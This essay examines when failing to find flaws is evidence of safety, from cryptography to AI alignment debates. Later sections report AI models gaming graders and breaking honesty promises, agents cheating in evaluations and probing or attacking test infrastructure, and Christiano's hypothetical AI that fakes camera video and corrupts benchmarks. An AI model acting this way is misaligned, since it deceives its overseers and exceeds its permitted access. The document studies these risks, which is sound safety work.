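# "We can't see how it fails, so it's safe": the security mindset and AI safety arguments

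## When is failing to find a flaw good evidence of safety?

People who build or assess a system often conclude that it is safe because nobody has thought of a way for it to fail. Computer security experts have long considered this inference weak, since an attacker needs only one way in and may think of one that the designers missed. In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this criticism to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, in two dialogues on the security mindset. He distinguished this mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, from "ordinary paranoia", the practice of imagining attacks and blocking each one. Some AI developers now write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and they have to decide how strongly a search that finds no dangers supports such an argument.

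Sometimes it is worth a lot. A mechanic who checks the brakes and finds nothing wrong has given the driver a good reason to trust them. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The assessors looked for failure modes, meaning particular ways in which the system can go wrong.
2. They found none that they had not already dealt with.
3. Had there been a serious flaw, they would probably have found it.
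4. Therefore the system probably has no serious flaw.

People usually leave step 3 unstated, though the conclusion depends on it. Without step 3, the reasoning is just an argument from ignorance, which means concluding that a claim is true because nobody has shown it false, or false because nobody has shown it true.

### Schneier's law

Cryptographers have long seen step 3 go wrong. In 1864 the mathematician Charles Babbage remarked that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of deciphering was convinced they could construct a cipher that nobody else could read. David Kahn made much the same observation in *The Codebreakers*, his history of the field. In 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the idea its modern form when he wrote that anyone, from novice to expert, can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. In 2004 the technology writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's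 law and restated it for security systems in general.

In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier says that Babbage and Kahn, in their older versions, were describing vanity, while he is objecting to people who fail to break their own cipher and then offer that failure as proof that it is strong. The failure proves very little, because a designer has already repaired every flaw he could see. He can't see any that remain, so he would report "I can't break it" whether or not the design was sound.

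In the documentation for his encryption program PGP, Phil Zimmermann described an encryption scheme he had devised as a student in the early 1970s. He thought it was brilliant and that even intelligence agencies couldn't crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, where cracking it was a homework exercise.

Schneier recommends having the best available cryptographers attack a design for years, and asking anyone who vouches for a system what they have broken themselves. Even specialists' designs need this scrutiny. When the US standards agency NIST invited submissions for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, 15 designs met its criteria. Schneier (1999) reported in *Security in the Real World* that cryptographers had broken four of them by June 1999, one during the question session after its presentation.

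Ordinary product testing provides little evidence of security. A tester can check whether a word processor prints by printing a page, but can't check whether a cipher is strong by encrypting and decrypting a file, because a worthless cipher would also return the original file. *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (Schneier, 1997) compares this to opening a safe with the right combination, which doesn't show whether a safecracker could get in. Schneier's claim that no amount of general beta testing will reveal a security flaw is a little too strong, since users sometimes find one by accident. But a thousand users working normally for a month will rarely produce the odd, deliberate input that an attacker would look for.

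A good record in use can also mislead for another reason. Safety engineers mostly guard against random faults, and a fault triggered by chance once in a billion runs may be tolerable. But an attacker who learns of it can trigger it on every run.

### When an argument from ignorance is reasonable

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, and several philosophers have held that a lack of evidence can justify only suspending judgement. The linguist Louise Cummings (2020) argues in *Arguing from Ignorance* that this sets a standard for knowledge that nobody could meet. In her example, a traveller looks at the timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train, does not see Newry, and reasonably concludes that the train does not stop there.

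Failing to find something is good evidence that it isn't there when two conditions hold. Cummings calls the first the closed world assumption, which is that the body of knowledge contains everything relevant to the question. The second is extensive search, meaning that somebody has searched that body of knowledge by every reasonable means. A timetable lists every stop, so a traveller who reads all of it and finds no mention of Newry can conclude that the service doesn't stop there. If the timetable is out of date or missing pages, the absence of Newry no longer supports that conclusion.

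Her example of the conditions failing is the early history of BSE, the cattle disease that broke out in Britain in the 1980s. People heard that they could keep eating beef because there was no evidence that BSE passed to humans. Scientists already knew that diseases of this type take years to cause symptoms, so the first months of the epidemic could not have produced evidence either way. Investigators later linked infected cattle to variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a new fatal brain disease in people (Cummings, 2002).

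In 1987, researchers concluded that there was no evidence of scrapie, a sheep disease related to BSE, passing to humans. They based this on a 15-year epidemiological study in France and a review of the world literature. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, counts this as a well-supported argument from ignorance. She also notes that scientists later used the result, by analogy, to assess BSE. Unlike scrapie, BSE had not yet been open to such a thorough search, so the assessment relied on evidence about a different disease.

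Both of her conditions concern step 3. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* traces the closed world assumption to formal logic, where it means assuming that if a proof were available, it would have been found. To infer that something is absent, a person needs some idea of how good they are at noticing it when it is present.

A test's ability to find a flaw also depends on the flaw. Cummings gives the example of a cholesterol drug that a company tests on 10,000 people. An expert panel sees no evidence of harm and concludes that the drug does none. The trial is strong evidence against common side effects, because one that strikes one patient in a thousand would almost certainly have appeared. It is weak evidence against rare ones, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 50,000 had only about an 18% chance of appearing even once.

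### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the strength of the inference exactly. Suppose that reviewers never report a flaw where there is none, and let *m* be the chance that they miss a serious flaw that does exist. Then

P(flaw, given a clean review) = P(flaw) × *m* ÷ [P(flaw) × *m* + P(no flaw)]

where P(flaw) on the right is the probability before the review. If that starting probability is 50%, the results are these:

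| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss a serious flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| One team that catches 90% of such flaws | 10% | 9% |
| One team that catches 20% | 80% | 44% |
| Five independent teams that each catch 20% | 33% | 25% |
| Five teams that each catch the same 20% | 80% | 44% |

A clean report from the weak team barely changes the probability. In the extreme case, described by Schneier's law, the designer has almost no chance of catching the remaining flaws, so the probability stays at about 50%.

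Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they differ from one another. It takes about ten independent weak teams to match one good team, and if the weak teams all trained in the same place and look for the same things, no number of them will be enough. Engineers have found the same problem with backup systems. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, and a single fire damaged all five because their control cables ran close together.

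The starting probability of a flaw matters too. If nine in ten designs of a certain kind have a serious flaw, and the good team finds none in this one, there is still a 47% chance that it has one. People can therefore agree completely about how well a system's reviewers did their job and still disagree substantially about whether the system is safe.

### Unknown unknowns

All of this assumes that reviewers know how to look for a serious flaw. An unknown unknown is a danger that the people assessing a system have not thought of, and so have neither listed nor measured. Schneier gives the example of art thieves in California who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. A homeowner who checked every door and window could have found nothing wrong, because the walls weren't on the list.

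A danger that is missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk. The Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way of allowing for it without having to name it. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a certain probability, they argue, the figure is really the probability of catastrophe *if the experts' argument is sound*. The argument may contain a mistake, and the full risk has to include that possibility:

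total risk = P(failure if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and if it is, the risk is 1%. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1% of 1%, or one in ten thousand. That is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a hundred times the stated figure. Refining the calculation until it yields one in a billion would barely change the total.

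A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as a lower bound on the rate of serious error. The raw retraction rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The raw rate is low partly because few people check the lesser journals, so the lack of a retraction there is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error must be higher. The mistake can be in the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, or the arithmetic. A bug that appears only with very large lists went unnoticed for nine years in a simple, widely used search routine in the standard Java libraries.

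When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. The objection that doubt should lower an estimate as often as it raises it holds for middling probabilities.

A harder problem, to my mind as a reader of the formula would put it, is where the risk *given a mistake* comes from.

A bridge can stand even if the proof that it will stand is unsound, and the 1% in the example is an assumption. Only someone with good independent grounds for thinking disaster unlikely can set that number very low, which makes the correction negligible.

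Because any argument might contain a mistake, Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is one in ten thousand, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a million. As with the five review teams, the gain disappears if both arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption.

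### How well people judge what is missing

Using the formula requires a guess about how much the analysis has left out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on how people make such guesses. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, to show why a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine, mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

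Other students saw a tree with three of its six branches removed. If they had fully accounted for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that they moved only part of that share. With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but the students put it at 14.0%. With battery, fuel and engine removed, it should have reached 61.1%, but they put it at 22.7%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that cars fail to start less often.

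The researchers repeated the test on car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The mechanics should have assigned 44.1% to "other" but assigned only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for students given the same shortened tree, though only 29 mechanics took part. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who know more about the subject correct better, but still not enough.

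The benchmark in these experiments is what people estimated when they saw the full tree, not repair records, so the results show that the groups were inconsistent but not which was nearer the truth. The results are still discouraging, because everyone in the study had heard of flat batteries. If people forget a familiar danger when a diagram omits it, they are unlikely to allow much for dangers that nobody has heard of.

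### Who was searching

Cryptography offers a rough measure of how often specialists overlook a flaw. In 2016 NIST invited designs for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and 69 submissions entered the first round. *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023), by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who worked on several of the submissions, reports that attacks had broken nearly half of the 69 by then. Of the 48 that were unbroken at the end of the first round, a quarter were broken later. These counts can only rise as new attacks are found. They include any design that an attack brought below the required strength, so not every break was a total collapse. Even so, the 50% starting probability in the example above looks about right for a new design by experts, and the designs still unbroken after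 a year or so of public attack carried considerable risk.

There was more reason to trust older systems, because people had been attacking them for longer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, the companies said, "have always existed". The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

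The companies have not named any algorithms. After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods, needs replacing. His advice does not establish that either family has been broken.

The flaws were there during all the years in which cryptographers drew confidence from the failure of every attack. Their confidence was reasonable, because years of failed attacks by human mathematicians are good evidence about what human mathematicians can break, and until recently they were the only attackers. But a catch rate applies only to a particular kind of searcher. If people are badly placed to see a flaw, a thousand experts working over several decades may be equivalent to many reviewers with the same blind spot (the bottom row of the table). Their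 failure to find a flaw is then weak evidence about what a different kind of searcher will find.

The same caution applies to the replacement standards. They rest on different mathematics, and the companies report that the weaknesses do not carry over. But outsiders cannot judge how hard the companies' models tried to break the new standards, or how likely they were to succeed if a flaw was there, because the companies are withholding their methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now means being able to change algorithms quickly rather than trusting any one of them.

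## What does the security mindset require beyond imagining attacks?

Yudkowsky's two dialogues on the security mindset are mostly about defences that don't depend on anyone foreseeing the attack. A network that can change its encryption quickly has this kind of defence, because it can recover even if its owners were wrong to trust one algorithm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research group Yudkowsky co-founded, published the dialogues in November 2017. In both, a security professional called Coral, whose views are broadly Yudkowsky's own, explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist.

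In the first dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber asks why security should be a separate subject, since programmers already have to stop their systems from misbehaving. Coral answers with a calculation. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system do something its designers never intended. Then only one input in 10²³⁰⁸ is bad, and a computer receiving a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not receive a bad one before the end of the universe.

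An attacker who understands the system chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. If a program doesn't check the length of its input, an attacker can work out a long string that overwrites part of the computer's memory and lets them take control.

Amber takes this to mean that the programmer faces a clever adversary. Coral says that is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Any process that searches hard for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered, whether or not anyone intends harm.

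### Removing an assumption

A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so she puts it in a protected part of the disk, encrypts it, and hides the key somewhere else. Amber thinks two hiding places are safer than one, and Coral asks whether seven would be safer still. Seven would add little safety, because anyone who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven keys, just as reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same flaws. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

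Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the system hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has nothing the system will accept as a password. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, so he doesn't have to think of every way somebody might.

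She still keeps the file private, in case someone secretly knows how to break the hash. But Yudkowsky wants the main defence to be one that should simply work, and has little faith in a series of weak ones. Coral says that if an amateur applied twenty home-made ciphers in sequence, an intern at the US National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

Her other main example is real. Companies used to send automatic emails from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive them. Some were bounced messages that still contained the original text, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have thought of this attack, judged it unlikely and moved on to something more urgent. Coral cares less about how likely it was than about the companies'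 false belief that the mail went nowhere, which meant they had no idea what was happening to it. She would send from an address the company controls, or keep the original text out of bounced messages.

The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. They don't wait for someone to show how an attacker could use it, because a crash proves that the code does not work as they thought.

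Yudkowsky applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Someone told him that an AGI was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast while running overnight. He replied that the system should measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a programmer has checked it, so that safety doesn't depend on a guess about speed. This replaces the assumption about speed with an assumption that the measurement can be trusted. Yudkowsky accepts that, in general, two true assumptions are better than one false one.

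### Restating a safety story

A "safety story" is Yudkowsky's term for the chain of assumptions and reasoning behind a belief that a system is safe. When Amber asks how to learn the deeper skill, Coral tells her to write this story down and ask whether she really believes each assumption, but warns that the advice probably won't work. Coral adds that the story must contain only neutral facts, without words such as "fails" or "enough" that depend on what Amber wants to happen.

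Amber needs several attempts:

1. The login system keeps attackers out. (This only restates the goal.)
2. Nobody can guess the password. (Why not?)
3. The password is too hard to guess. (How hard is too hard?)
4. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

Coral has to supply the fourth version herself. She then splits the limit on guesses into three further claims: the system rejects attempts made less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

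Entropy measures unpredictability. A password chosen at random from 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, has 50 bits of entropy. At one guess per second each, 300,000 connections can make roughly 7.8 × 10¹¹ guesses in a month (about 2.6 million seconds), which covers less than 0.1% of the possible passwords. A critic can dispute any of these numbers more easily than the claim that the password is "too hard to guess".

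Even the numerical version relies on an unstated assumption. Entropy is an average, so it does not limit an attacker's success when some passwords are more likely than others. If one user in ten picks "password" and the rest choose at random from 2⁵⁶ strings, the entropy is almost 51 bits, yet an attacker who tries "password" first gets into one account in ten. The story needs the stronger claim that no password has more than a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of being the right one.

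The limit of one guess per second also has a gap, because it applies only at the login page. A thief with the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machines. At a billion a second, he could try all 2⁵⁰ in about 13 days. So the hash makes the theft harmless only if the passwords are stronger than this or the hash function is deliberately slow. Yudkowsky meant the figures only as an illustration, and both gaps are much easier to find in his version than in Amber's. But the exercise cannot test an assumption that nobody thinks to write down, so it will miss some unknown unknowns.

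He was trying to do the same for AGI by replacing "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with claims about which versions of a neural network its training can produce, and what those versions would do. He acknowledged that his draft still contained too much language about goals. The difficulty of guessing a password depends on a few numbers, but nobody yet has comparable numbers for what a trained network will try to do.

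### New systems and long odds

Someone building a familiar kind of system can look up the standard defences and use components that experts have checked. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is about projects too new to have either. In it, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to start thinking about security once a prototype works. When Amber worries that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money, he pictures the drones behaving as planned and replies that of course the company won't program them to give money to just anyone.

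Coral thinks the project is hopeless. She says that nobody can add security to a finished system, and that building it in from the start would take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. Amber pleads that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would still be worth a great deal. Coral replies that extra effort multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rather than adding percentage points. The table shows the effect of good advice that multiplies the odds by five.

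| Chance of success before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 5 to 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 75 to 85 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 45 to 1 | 98% |

The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky doesn't derive this, but it is plausible for a project that needs many things to go right. If it needs ten things and each has a 25% chance, the project succeeds about one time in a million. Making one of the ten certain only raises that to about four in a million.

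The curve does not show where a project starts, and the million-to-one odds are just Coral's guess. A commenter on the second dialogue asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The commenter also pointed to PayPal, which succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, although its founders had no idea at first that fraud would be a problem. That counts against the claim that security has to be there from the beginning, at least for a company that can survive its early losses.

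### When is ordinary paranoia enough?

Another commenter, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, argued that tolerating some losses is often rational. Banks lose money to fraud every year, but the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs, and the elaborate precautions that security experts recommend could cost more than they save. The commenter added that if the experts were right, the world financial system would be about to collapse. Someone replied that a firm with many small security holes can't be sure they will stay small, and should at least look for cases where such losses suddenly grew.

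Coral concedes much of this. She thinks it's sensible to fix bugs as they appear when the software can't destroy anything important. She would worry less even about the drones if they carried little cash, the company could repay every customer, and daily checks of paper receipts would expose any error. So the two sides mainly disagree about which systems can do only limited damage and give their owners time to repair it, which would exclude an AI that could do irreversible harm.

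Readers also disputed that the security mindset is a separate talent that many people cannot learn. Amber had already suggested that hashing the passwords was just a cleverer idea than hiding the keys, which would put the two skills on a continuum. Coral answers that the distinction still matters, even though real categories are often fuzzy. As evidence that the deeper skill is rare, she cites the many websites that require capitals and digits, and so accept "Password1!" but reject a long string of ordinary words that is much harder to guess. A commenter replied that entropy is not so easy to measure, because a server receives the password but no information about how the user chose it.

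A defender of the dialogue agreed that Yudkowsky had given little evidence that the skill is often untrainable. One anecdote suggests that it can be taught. A medical equipment company sent one of its developers to courses and hacker conferences until, after some years, he could judge outside experts' work. The first dialogue relies little on the claim that the skill is often untrainable, since anyone can list assumptions and try to remove some. The second relies on it more, because Coral dismisses Mr Topaz partly on the ground that he can't learn.

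### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, questions whether computer security is a good guide to AI. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI doom at around 5%, thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to apply. A language model loses little performance when engineers swap neighbouring layers, and it usually still works if they double its size and change nothing else. Similar changes to a cryptographic protocol or a rocket would be disastrous.

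Pope also argues that training has no adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt, and soon it will block almost none. But if an alignment technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, using the technique doesn't make it less likely to work the next time. Pope accepts that hostile users attack finished models, but notes that the models don't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make them misbehave.

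Critics reply that training can cause trouble without being hostile. It searches a vast number of possible networks for ones that score well, and some may score well for reasons nobody intended. Coral makes the same point about optimization. Pope answers that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but that the possibility of one does not make today's training adversarial. Pope thinks the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile AI, and considers this much easier than Yudkowsky does.

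Both arguments can be right about different cases. Suppose 1% of the candidate networks have a hidden flaw. If the flaw does not affect their scores, selection leaves the share at about 1%, as Pope expects. But if the flaw raises their scores, and each round of selection doubles the odds that a remaining network has it, flawed networks will make up 91% of the total after ten rounds, even with no adversary involved. A lot depends on whether training rewards the flaws that developers fail to notice.

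### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment on one such flaw. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* studies whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which kind a model is.

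The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

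| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the amount varied.

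This is evidence for Pope's critics, because more training made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought would earn a reward, even though nobody was attacking it. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a released product. The experiment also did not test whether an alignment technique loses its effect over time. Højmark and colleagues cite only preliminary evidence on that question, from earlier work in which alignment training generalised less well when a model was more aware of its graders.

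Cheating rates give Pope more support. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. In one scenario, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, released within a week of each other, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

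Such a wide spread suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to the same conclusion in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. If developers can train most of the cheating away, it looks more like the ordinary engineering problem that Pope describes.

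A low cheating rate may still rise when conditions change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on single agents will hold for a team. This result doesn't refute Pope's 99%, which was the success rate of a training method.

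Developers can also try forbidding the cheats they know about, which is ordinary paranoia in Yudkowsky's sense. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks. Strict instructions that listed the prohibited behaviour cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems that ran the test.

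AISI saw a more extreme case after its own setup error made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it might have succeeded against less secure systems. The safety of AISI's systems did not depend on the model obeying the rules.

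## Do arguments that alignment will work rest on a failure of imagination?

AISI's systems stayed safe even though the model broke the rules. Similarly, some alignment researchers want a training method that produces a trustworthy AI however neural networks turn out to behave. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes how he looks for such a method. He would count the theoretical search as a success once nobody can tell a plausible story about how the method leads to disaster, which at first sight is the mistake that Schneier's law describes.

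The disaster Christiano has in mind is "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on what networks learn in practice. He wants a method that works even if what they learn is unfavorable, and whose drawbacks are small enough that developers would use it.

### Proposals and failure stories

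His work alternates between proposing a method and telling a failure story, a plausible account of how that method leads to disaster. His simplest example trains an AI on human judgements:

1. The AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action it takes.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

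In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans give it influence that the raters can't see and that it can use to tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than any real one, so the search selects a plan that secretly gathers resources and fakes the video.

Christiano then adds detail to check whether the story is coherent. Suppose the developers want a new computing cluster. The AI chooses settings that open a security hole, sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. He didn't know whether or when this would happen, though he thought it pretty likely eventually. The story was consistent with everything he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to reject the method. In the 2026 experiments on o3, later versions sided more with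 their grader, which is some evidence for the same concern, though siding with a grader is much less extreme than faking a camera feed.

His next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. This fails if the AI has learned things over a long training process about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and nobody can split that knowledge into pieces for assistants to check. So he considered searching only for models of the world that a person could understand.

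His first failure story broke down at this point. He had imagined an AI that modelled everything atom by atom, which would give people too many low-level facts without telling them whether anyone had hacked the camera. But no computer can simulate a world that includes itself in that much detail. When he rewrote the story with a model that was merely unfamiliar to humans, the same problem arose.

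A commenter on the post compared this loop to a standard technique in programming. The researcher wants a method *x* that is safe in every situation *y*. They choose an *x*, look for a *y* that breaks it, add that *y* to a list, and then look for a new *x* that survives the whole list. The loop ends when no *y* breaks the current method. A program can sometimes prove that no such *y* exists, but a person can only report that they haven't found one. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a *y* if one existed.

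### Christiano's defence

Another commenter pointed out that Christiano was asking for a method that nobody can think of a way to break, rather than one that has no plausible way to fail. Christiano replied that the distinction wouldn't matter until somebody had a method with no known failure story, which felt a long way off. Until then, he uses failure stories to reject methods, and one good story is enough to reject a method. He would be arguing from ignorance only if he reached a method for which nobody could think of such a story.

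He has some reasons to think that finding no failure story would then be stronger evidence of safety than a designer's "I can't break it". He treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, so even an unlikely flaw counts. When he can't find a story, he specifies the method in more detail, because failures are easier to find in a concrete method.

At best, he expects persuasive arguments for safety rather than a proof, backed by several years in which researchers look for a believable failure story and don't find one. He thinks the experiments that follow could still reveal failures nobody anticipated. Before using a method where failure would be catastrophic, he would want people to attack the system with hostile inputs and to alter the training in ways that seem as bad as possible without breaking the safety argument's assumptions.

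Christiano put the chance of finding a method that passes his test at 25–50%. This estimate doesn't cover how often a method that passes would be safe. He says his optimism comes largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that even a failed search would probably identify simple situations in which misalignment looks inevitable.

Christiano's own history offers a little evidence about how quickly such a search finds flaws. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked him why he hadn't looked for a new method sooner, given an early objection to the assistant-based approach. The objection was that people who know only one of two languages can't supervise an AI that translates between them. Christiano recalled discussing it at a workshop in about 2016. He still thought until mid-2017 that the approach might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had decided it needed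 fundamental additions.

He was doing more applied work in those years, and he says he could always tell some story about how the approach might fail, so he never wrongly judged it safe. Even so, after someone pointed out the flaw, he took a year or more to see how serious it was.

### How strict is the test?

A commenter placed Christiano's method in the middle of a five-step scale:

| Standard | When the developers are satisfied |
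|---|---|
| Naive alignment | They can tell a story about how the method works |
| Typical-case alignment | They have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case alignment (Christiano's) | They have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | They have tried hard and can't think of any logically and physically possible failure |
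| Security mindset | They can also argue for safety from concrete, neutral premises that are each very likely true |

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at naive alignment and the better ones to stop at typical-case alignment. "Ordinary paranoia" is a stricter standard here than in Yudkowsky's dialogues. The bottom row closely matches his exercise of writing out a safety story.

Christiano answered that his standard can become ordinary paranoia, since researchers can keep searching until even their most plausible failure story is obviously absurd. He saw the security mindset as a later stage of the same work. After failing for a while to find a failure story, researchers can ask why none seems possible and try to write an argument that there can't be one. Unlike a failed search, such an argument could rule out failures that nobody had imagined, provided its premises were true.

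Until someone has that argument, a lot depends on what counts as "plausible". A comment written for the *Alignment Newsletter* offered a failure story that fits every method, so no method can pass if the story counts as plausible. In the story, the designers overlook some situation, and the AI learns a rule that works in all the situations they considered but fails in the one they missed.

Christiano said that this is roughly where he starts. He then tries to work out what the AI has learned and why it would kill people, and drops the story if the details contradict each other. This is a sensible way to choose research problems. But nobody can give the details of an unknown unknown, so a test that requires details will tend to miss it. The commenter also doubted that they could apply the test, because it relied so much on Christiano's intuition. That reliance makes it hard to bring in independent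 reviewers.

### The comparison with cryptography

Christiano points to early cryptography as a precedent. Researchers began by telling stories about how someone might learn part of a secret, and only gradually developed exact definitions of security. Wei Dai, a programmer known for early work on cryptography and digital money, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had Dai.

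He wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if someone took him through cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His impression was that theorists can usually describe an attack that a system's security proof doesn't cover, and that the developers have other priorities. After skimming a paper on the security of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, he guessed that this was true of SSH. He also doubted the comparison between security and alignment, because he saw alignment as more about not creating an adversary in the first place, an objection close to Pope's.

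If Christiano is right, most security failures happen because people ignore failure stories they already have, and his method would help by making them take those stories seriously. But cryptography also has failures for which people had no specific story. Cryptographers always knew that better mathematics might break their systems, but this general warning didn't lead them to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

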